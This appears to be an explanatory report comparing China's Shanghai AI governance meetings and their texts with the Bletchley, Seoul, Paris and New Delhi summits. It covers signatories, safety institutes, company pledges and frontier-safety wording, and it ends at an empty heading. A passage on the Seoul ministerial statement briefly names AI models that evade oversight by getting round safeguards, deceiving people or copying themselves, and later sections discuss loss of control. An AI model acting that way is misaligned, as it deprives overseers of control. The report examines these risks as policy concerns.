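# China's Shanghai AI governance meeting compared with the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

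## What are the Shanghai meeting and the AI summit series?

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence (AI). Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. The Shanghai meeting, whose full name is the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, is China's own. China has held it every July since 2024 as part of the World AI Conference (WAIC), a trade fair and conference that has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018.

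The summit series and the Shanghai meeting started from different concerns. The first summit was about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Frontier safety is the work of preventing severe harm from such models, either because people misuse them or because people can no longer direct, correct or stop them, which specialists call loss of control. Around the time of the first summits, several governments set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models and research their risks. Chinese officials have put more weight on capacity building, which means helping countries, especially poorer ones, gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to build and use AI. They address this offer to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, among which China counts itself. Both sets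 of documents cover safety and capacity building, but in different proportions.

### The summit series

The summits have no charter or permanent secretariat. A government volunteers to host, chooses the title and agenda, and invites other governments along with companies and researchers.

| Date | Official title | Host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) |
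| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France (Paris), with India as co-chair |
| 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India (New Delhi) |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland |

The handover to Switzerland shows how informal the arrangement is. In late January 2026 the Swiss government announced that it wanted to hold the 2027 summit, had secured the funding and had been working closely with India. The final decision would be made in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three weeks later the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told leaders there that Geneva was ready and that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The Swiss communications office,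 BAKOM, has since set the dates and a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to its *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The summits have grown. Representatives of 29 governments and executives from a few AI companies attended Bletchley. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and New Delhi lasted five days and brought many investment pledges. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that some policymakers in New Delhi felt they were at a trade fair more than a diplomatic gathering. The summits' format differed sharply from Shanghai's in 2023 but differs much less now.

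Each summit has produced at least one non-binding text that governments endorse by name. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's first day, according to a *Guardian* report that the Chinese newspaper Global Times relayed in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*. Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement. The New Delhi count was 88, which Nolan notes includes international organisations as well as countries. China has endorsed some of these texts but not others.

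### The Shanghai meeting

WAIC grew out of industrial policy. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces it to the 2017 national AI plan, in which the Chinese government aimed to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Shanghai's city government then listed the conference among the "hub-type innovation platforms" in its own AI plan for 2019–2021. The early editions were best known for celebrity speakers such as Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, who debated the future of AI in 2019. WAIC had some diplomatic ambition from the start, since President Xi Jinping sent the first conference a letter calling for countries to cooperate on AI, but the early editions had no intergovernmental session like the present one.

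The organisers added a governance meeting in July 2024. The thinking behind it dates from October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative states China's position and did not need any other government's approval. People's Daily Online (2024), a Communist Party organ, called the 2024 Shanghai event "an important step to implement" it. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, likewise describes that year's Shanghai declaration as a way to extend and carry out the Initiative's principles.

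Chinese officials and state media have an obvious interest in tracing everything back to an initiative of Xi's, but here the wording partly supports them. In 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu praised the Initiative as a blueprint and urged countries to follow four principles: a people-centred approach, AI for the good of humanity, fairness and inclusiveness, and joint governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2025). The same four principles, barely reworded, appear near the top of the document issued in Shanghai a year later.

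| Dates | Most senior speaker | Document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4–6 July 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance |
| 26–28 July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| 17–20 July 2026 | President Xi Jinping | Chair's Statement |

The main speaker's rank is the clearest sign of how much the Chinese leadership has come to care about the event. Nobody of the standing of Li, China's second-ranked official, had attended before 2024, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Xi came in person for the first time in 2026. The presidents and prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke after him, as did the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. At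 the 2024 opening, the most prominent foreign guests were the president of Brazil's supreme court and the heads of a development bank and a UN agency.

Attendance is harder to track, because the published figures measure at least three different things.

The largest attendance figures are for visitors to the fair. More than 300,000 people came in 2024 to see exhibits from over 500 companies, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 400,000 visitors in 2026. These people were mostly looking at robots and software. The leaders spoke across the street from the expo hall, according to Samm Sacks, who attended in 2026 and wrote about it in DigiChina's *Forum*.

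The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official delegations to the 2026 event as a whole, and that about 80 took part in the governance meeting itself.

The available figure for 2025 is of this last kind. Concordia AI reports a ministerial meeting between China and over 30 other countries and international organisations. Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (2024), a press release on the 2024 event, also reports ministerial-level officials from over 30 countries. The 30 of 2025 is more fairly compared with the 80 of 2026 than with the 102, because the apparent tripling from 30 to 102 partly reflects a change in what the organisers counted. The increase from 30 to 80 is still large, though the 2026 figure is for "representatives", whose rank the city government does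 not give.

### What kind of document each meeting issued

None of the three Shanghai documents lists signatories. This is puzzling in the case of the 2024 declaration, which is worded as an agreement between parties. The English text, published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office as the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), repeatedly uses the phrase "we agree" and at one point uses "we decide" about combating disinformation together, but it does not name any government.

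Accounts from the time differ on how the declaration was issued and by whom. The Foreign Ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) says the conference "issued" it. *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), on the Shanghai Municipal Government's website, describes the event as "adopting" it, while China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) says the city released it. According to Concordia AI (2024), Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced the text at the opening ceremony. Thome writes that "signatories" agreed to its five headings, but names no signatories.

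It therefore cannot be established who adopted the declaration. No public record identifies a state that did, and the closing lines suggest that no group of states negotiated and signed it. There the drafters "look forward to positive responses from governments", as well as from scientists and industry, which reads more like an appeal from the organisers than a text those governments had just agreed to. Some delegations may still have approved the wording in private.

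The status of the 2025 action plan is a little clearer. The Foreign Ministry published the full text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), on its website and attributed it jointly to the conference and the High-Level Meeting. Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued under WAIC's name, not directly by the central government, and that no ministry or agency was publicly assigned to carry it out. The ministers who met the same day produced no immediate result of their own. An action plan would normally bind someone to act, at least politically, but it is hard to say whom this one binds.

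In 2026 the organisers accurately titled their document a chair's statement, which is a summary that the host issues in its own name and that participants do not sign. It is a standard diplomatic device for when guests cannot agree on a joint text or the host would rather not ask them to. The opening paragraphs of Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) report what "the Conference" noted, recognised and called for. Fifteen numbered points follow, most of them phrased as things that "we should" do. According to an unattributed account of the conference's results carried by the share-trading platform Webull (2026), China as host summarised the participants' views "on the basis of extensive consultation".

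It is unknown how extensive the consultation was. The statement was out by early afternoon on 17 July, the first of the event's four days, judging by the time stamp on MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Xi had given his speech that morning. Most of the drafting must have happened beforehand, so the text cannot be a record of four days' discussion. Governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of that summit, so the timing alone is not a flaw, but their signatures show that they had accepted the wording.

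### Why signatures matter when nothing is binding

Neither a summit declaration nor the Shanghai chair's statement creates legal obligations, but governments must explicitly endorse a declaration. Their officials have to read the wording, get approval at home and let the host publish the country's name. Critics can then cite the text against them. A country's absence from the list is also informative. The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris statement, and Britain had to explain why. Delegations in Shanghai did not have to endorse or reject the chair's statement, so they could attend and disagree with much of it without saying so.

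For this reason, the Shanghai documents are good evidence of what China wants but much weaker evidence of what anyone else has accepted. They are probably still some evidence of what others accept, because a host that wants its guests to return will hesitate to attribute to them views they would publicly reject. The Foreign Ministry also reports that the foreign leaders who spoke in 2026 "echoed" Xi's proposals, but this is again the host's description of its guests.

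Signatures can also be overrated. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but Nolan found it thin on operational detail. A text that 88 parties can sign may require very little of them. New Delhi's 88 is also not comparable with Shanghai's 102, because it is a count of endorsements and Shanghai's figure is a count of guests.

China can get named support from other governments when it seeks it. Three days before the 2024 meeting opened, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building, which over 140 countries supported, according to People's Daily Online. On 16 July 2026, the eve of that year's conference, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to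 establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Of the figures from Shanghai that week, only the 29 counts governments' signatures, and those were on the WAICO agreement, not the chair's statement.

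## Which summit texts did China sign, and which did it not?

China endorsed the main declarations of the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits, but none of the governments' texts from Seoul. Some summits produced several texts, and the hosts did not offer all of them to China, so a missing signature does not always mean that China refused to sign.

### Bletchley Park

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation of academics. Wu spoke at the opening plenary, and the delegation asked that developing countries have more say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

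The invitation was controversial in Britain, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that week that some of the criticism came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw it. She said Beijing had "a fundamentally different attitude to the West about AI" and saw it as a means of state control, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. She also argued that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to what it agreed. Sunak answered in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

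Truss's point about compliance was fairly weak, since the declaration contains little specific enough to break. Other British lawmakers asked whether China belonged in meetings about sensitive technology at all. Britain partly accepted their concern in how it arranged the second day.

On that day Sunak chaired a smaller session on testing AI models for "like-minded" governments. The resulting text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and several AI companies, but not China. It is a chair's statement, like the one issued in Shanghai in 2026, but it names the governments concerned.

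It is unclear whether Wu attended the senior meeting. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said the day before that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Wu did not appear in the group photograph. But the Chinese science ministry then said that Wu had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials were present on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

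The ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. Reuters reported speculation that Britain wanted to show a united front, and suggested that Wu may have been too junior to appear beside the US vice president. Sunak said afterwards that those who had predicted no agreement with China were wrong. China had signed the declaration, but it had not agreed to the testing proposal.

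### Seoul

Three different groups made commitments in Seoul, and China's position differs for each.

Heads of government met online on 21 May 2024 and agreed the Seoul Declaration, with an annexed statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. These are the same governments that the Bletchley testing statement names. China could not sign because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

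Technology ministers met in person the next day, and 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement. This is the clearest case of China declining a summit text. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Seoul list. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia all signed, so countries did not simply split between the West and the Global South.

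No official Chinese explanation appears to be on record, so any account of China's reasons is conjecture. China may have disliked the substance, because the ministers went further than Bletchley in accepting that governments should promote outside evaluations of frontier models and help identify thresholds of severe risk. The ministers also planned to work through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and China had no national institute at the time. Beijing may instead have resented its exclusion from the leaders' session.

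Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The only Chinese one was the start-up Zhipu AI, listed as Zhipu.ai in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms before the summit. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit nine months later, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

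The British government said the list included representation from China. That is fair if it refers to industry, but a company's signature does not commit its government.

### Paris

China signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Beijing sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who far outranked Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley. Zhang told the summit that China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share achievements in AI, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK.

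A British government spokesperson said that the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and a source close to the organisers connected the American refusal to sign with that stance. Britain wanted more from the statement, while Vance was worried about governments doing too much, and neither stated objection concerned China.

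The signatories also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. China signed this text nine months after declining to sign in Seoul, which suggests that it had objected to the Seoul text or how it came about, not to the summit series.

Counts of the Paris signatories vary. The first list, in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names 57 countries, counting the Vatican. The statement then lists 15 organisations, including the European Commission, the African Union Commission and the AI company Hugging Face.

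Every count of the signatories includes China, but the totals differ. Two days after the summit, CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) put the number of countries at 61. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission. Probably a few governments signed late and outlets differed on which signatories to count as countries and which as organisations. Sixty-one countries, the Vatican and the two unions would make 64, but this is a guess.

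### New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 was the first summit text since the Bletchley Declaration that China, the United States and Britain all endorsed. The version of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The organisers first announced 88. The list includes Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

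The United States has probably changed its position since Paris more because of the declaration's text than because of any new enthusiasm for global governance. Nolan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in New Delhi. Kratsios would have had little objection to the declaration, because it describes nearly all its initiatives as voluntary.

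It is unclear at what level China took part. The declaration lists countries but not their delegates, and Nolan's account of the summit does not name a Chinese representative.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The leaders' statement of intent from Seoul led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members work together on research and testing. The US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the ten initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some meetings.

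Kenya became a member without signing the leaders' statement, so China's exclusion from the leaders' session does not by itself explain why China did not join. DigiChina reports three theories that observers discussed in private. Chinese bureaucracy may have been too slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina does not choose between them but thinks the lack of an institute was at least part of the problem.

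In July 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, argued publicly for a Chinese institute that could take part in the network. So did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began setting up bodies that might serve as that institute.

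China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event of the Paris summit. The list of side events described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

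The equivalence is only partial. Britain's institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and over 100 staff, and it tests models itself. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that CnAISDA had its own staff or budget, and its website was only in English. They concluded that its main function was to represent China abroad. Geopolitechs called it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. Several member institutions do evaluate models, including by testing whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

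CnAISDA's stated concerns, however, are closer to those of the original British and American institutes than some newer institutes' are. Its launch document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their institutes in January 2025.

The government's role was at first uncertain. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the association in Paris, wrote that it had government support. According to Concordia AI, a serving official first confirmed this publicly in July 2025, at a safety session that CnAISDA organised at WAIC. The official worked for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

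China's position on the network remains vague. In the launch document, the UN is the central platform for AI governance, and safety institutes have a supporting role, discussing common risks and sharing good practice. The document supports "international AI security research networks" in general, but contains neither a request to join the existing one nor any criticism of it. China now has a body that could plausibly join, which it lacked in November 2024.

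It is unclear whether the members would accept it. The United States has put one of CnAISDA's institutions, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade restriction list. Singer and colleagues saw better prospects with Singapore and Britain, because Singapore has worked with the same academy on testing models for weaknesses and Britain's institute has contacted Chinese organisations.

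### The Chinese companies' own commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments. CAICT announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry led the work on them. According to Singer, 16 of the 17 companies had not signed such a pledge before, which implies that Zhipu signed both these commitments and the ones in Seoul.

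The two pledges overlap considerably, and some of the wording is identical. Under either pledge, companies promise to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to build safety into how they are organised.

The two sets of commitments differ most on thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, each company must define the level at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how it will stay below that level. It promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot do so. The Chinese commitments put more weight on securing data and infrastructure, and include a line on open-source models, where Chinese firms are strong. They are not built around red lines like Seoul's, so a Chinese signatory could probably honour its pledge without ever saying what would make it stop developing or deploying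 a model. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, but this too is conjecture.

There is a similar gap on publication. Each Seoul signatory promised to publish its own safety framework before the Paris summit. For the Chinese commitments, CAICT and the alliance set up a website that briefly summarizes 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these relatively generic, with little detail on what any individual company does.

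The organisers released a revised version at the CnAISDA session in July 2025. It gave slightly more attention to frontier risks, without defining them, and added a promise to take part in international dialogue. Concordia AI reports that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joined the original 17, which would make 22. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The website may have kept the original signatories' names, so 22 is best read as the number of companies that have signed at least one version.

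The Seoul commitments are stricter on paper, but that matters less if companies ignore them. AI Frontiers, writing after the July 2025 conference, called compliance uneven worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul-style framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI. In July 2025 they published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators, along with an evaluation of 18 models against them.

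The domestic pledge may also matter more than its voluntary status suggests. Singer notes that recommendations and a self-discipline pledge from the same industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Government endorsements by text

The table leaves out the company pledges, which no government signed.

| Text | China | United States | Britain |
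| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley chair's statement on safety testing (2023) | Not named | Named | Named |
| Seoul Declaration and statement of intent (2024) | Not invited to the session | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Attended, did not sign | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

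## How do the documents differ on frontier safety and development?

The summits covered frontier safety in most detail at Seoul in May 2024, and in much less detail afterwards. The first Shanghai declaration, issued two months after Seoul, had almost nothing on the subject, but China had added a good deal by 2026. Every text on both sides also covers development, which takes up most of the Shanghai documents and the latest summit declaration.

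### The summit texts

The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as the most advanced general-purpose models, along with some narrower systems that have harmful capabilities. It warns that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them or because they don't behave as humans intended. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They considered the risks urgent because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

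The declaration covers more than safety. It opens with the benefits of AI for health, education and food security, and the signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building". But capacity building appears in only one clause, which provides no programme or money.

The Seoul ministers went beyond the worrying fields and general problem of control named at Bletchley, and described capabilities that a tester can look for. In paragraph 1.3 of their statement, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they recognised a severe risk if a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 1.4 adds models that can evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers also hoped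 to have proposals on thresholds of severe risk ready before the Paris summit.

The Paris statement contains no such proposals. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has one paragraph on safety, which is three sentences long. In it, the signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commended the two earlier summits, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity" (roughly, false or misleading content). They did not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm. The first of their six priorities was to make AI more accessible to reduce digital divides. Some governments also launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects with resources such as computing power, data and training.

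The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi went further in the same direction. "Secure and Trusted AI" is one of its seven themes, but it does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". One sentence seems to be a weaker version of a sentence from Bletchley. The Bletchley signatories in 2023 called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks", while the New Delhi signatories in 2026 noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. They supported industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, policies that enable innovation, and a shared online collection of tools and benchmarks. Most of the other themes concern wider access to AI, skills, scientific research and economic growth.

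### The Shanghai texts

The safety section of the 2024 Shanghai declaration mostly covers issues other than frontier safety. In the English version from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, the declaration attaches importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection". It then discusses hacking, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. Most of these concerns would have been familiar to internet regulators in 2015. The declaration also calls for countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk and to keep humans supervising them, but it doesn't mention models that might themselves have dangerous abilities.

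The 2025 action plan, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains more frontier safety measures. Point 10 proposes a system for testing and evaluating risks, information sharing about threats, emergency response, and research on interpretability, meaning the ability to work out why a model behaves as it does. Other sections propose platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Concordia AI took the plan as a sign of growing support for including safety in capacity building and open-source work. However, the plan is vague about what these measures are for, and it has no equivalent of Seoul's paragraphs on weapons and evasion of oversight.

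The 2026 chair's statement has four consecutive points on safety. Point 7 calls for laws, monitoring and early warning to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Point 8 is the closest any Shanghai document comes to Bletchley. In it, the host warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten power, finance, telecommunications and transport systems, and asks leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and add guardrails to their models. Point 9 calls for clear limits on what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may decide and do.

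Point 10 proposes crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale". This could matter for loss of control, but the proposal appears in a paragraph about terrorists and organised crime, so the drafters may have had only malicious use in mind. None of the four points mentions chemical or biological weapons, deception by AI systems, or thresholds.

The English in Jiemian's version also obscures some of the meaning. Point 8 has the awkward phrase "security of and in the use of ICTs", where the Chinese text in CCTV News' *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明* (2026) uses the ordinary word for cybersecurity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the change from "AI safety" in the 2025 English text to "security risks" in the 2026 one is weak evidence of a change in meaning.

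### Counting the paragraphs

A simple way to compare the texts is to count how many paragraphs, points or themes are mainly about safety. This count excludes the Bletchley Declaration because its paragraphs are unnumbered and mix safety with other subjects.

| Text | Unit counted | Mainly on safety | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Numbered paragraphs under its three themes | 6 of 13 | 46% |
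| Shanghai declaration (2024) | Unnumbered paragraphs under its five headings | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Paris statement (2025) | Main paragraphs | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Shanghai action plan (2025) | Points | 1 of 13 | 8% |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Themes | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| Shanghai chair's statement (2026) | Points | 4 of 15 | 27% |

The Seoul figure does not change much under different counting rules. Including the preamble and the closing section adds two paragraphs on safety and four on other subjects, which makes 8 of 19, or 42%. The figure for the 2025 action plan depends far more on the rules. At least six other points contain some provision on safety or data security, and counting them raises the figure to 7 of 13, a larger share than Seoul's.

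The Shanghai figures also show that a count is a poor guide to content. The share is almost the same for 2024 and 2026, but only the 2026 document mentions frontier models and agents. The share fell sharply in 2025, even though the drafters were adding testing, emergency response and interpretability. The count is decent evidence that the Seoul ministers organised their text around safety more than any other drafters did, but it cannot show whether Shanghai has become more serious about frontier risk. The wording is much better evidence for that.

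### Rights of people and rights of countries

The documents from the first three summits all refer to human rights. The Bletchley signatories wanted to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms", and the Paris signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based". At Seoul, the leaders' declaration added "democratic values", but the ministers' statement, which China declined to sign, mentions human rights and not democracy.

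The phrase "human rights" does not appear in any of the three Shanghai documents. The equal rights they mention belong to states. The 2024 declaration calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries", and the 2026 statement repeats this almost word for word. The 2025 plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. The documents do include some protections for individuals, covering personal data, bias, the digital rights of women and children, and the dignity of workers. But a critic could more easily use a general commitment to human rights to challenge a government than a promise to protect personal data from theft.

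China signed the human rights language at Bletchley and in Paris, so its position is less rigid than its own texts suggest. The summits' language has also changed. The New Delhi declaration does not mention human rights, and its signatories promised to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". On this point it is closer to the Shanghai documents than to the Bletchley Declaration. A UN speech in Shanghai, published by UN India, included the sentence "Human rights must be protected", which the hosts left out of their statement.

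The Shanghai texts also extend equality between countries to trade. The 2024 drafters wanted countries to avoid "technical barriers", and the 2026 statement includes a call for stable supply chains and fair competition for companies from all countries. These phrases are probably aimed in part at American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese contacts at the conference called export controls and trade blacklists their main grievance. The Shanghai texts therefore treat development partly as a matter of who may buy what, a subject the summit texts largely avoid.

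### Xi on loss of control

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the Shanghai audience that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked them to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. Neither phrase is in the English version of the chair's statement. The Foreign Ministry's summary of the speech omits the sentence on loss of control, but summaries leave out many things, and state media published the speech in full.

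Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. At a Politburo study session in January, Xi had talked about loss of control over future technologies in general. Arcesati was cautious about what Xi meant, because "controllable" is an old term in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati therefore did not think it clear that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), although the word "inherent" was one hint that they might.

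The Chinese version of the chair's statement slightly strengthens the hint. Point 9, on agents, uses the same pair of Chinese terms as Xi did, though this is not visible in the English translation. There, the first term describes safety built into the agent itself, and the second describes risks that come from using it. If Xi meant the same distinction, "inherent" risks would include flaws in the model, not only misuse by people, but it would still be unclear which flaws he had in mind.

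Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focused more on why the wording had changed. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, or mention it briefly in a list. In Lu's view, catastrophic risk seemed distant to them while Chinese models lagged behind, but now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to address shared international concerns if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Lu's account is compatible with Arcesati's, because a government could adopt the vocabulary of AI safety to look like a responsible leader and mean something broader by it than a safety researcher would.

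MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, takes the sentence as a warning that AI could escape human control. This is the natural reading, but Xi did not explain how it might happen or what the measures would be. His speech gave specific figures for development but no comparable ones for safety. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

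Analysts who attended the conference had different impressions of how far the concern extends. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference groundbreaking and saw a major change in Chinese thinking on safety since 2025. Alvin Wang Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, and that regulators still cared mostly about information security and politically sensitive content. This is partly because Triolo wrote mainly about research institutes that evaluate models, while Graylin drew on contacts in companies and close to the regulators. Graylin's account of the regulators may already be out of date. China's AI regulator has flagged both loss of control and biological risks, according to a September headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

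### What experts discussed in Shanghai

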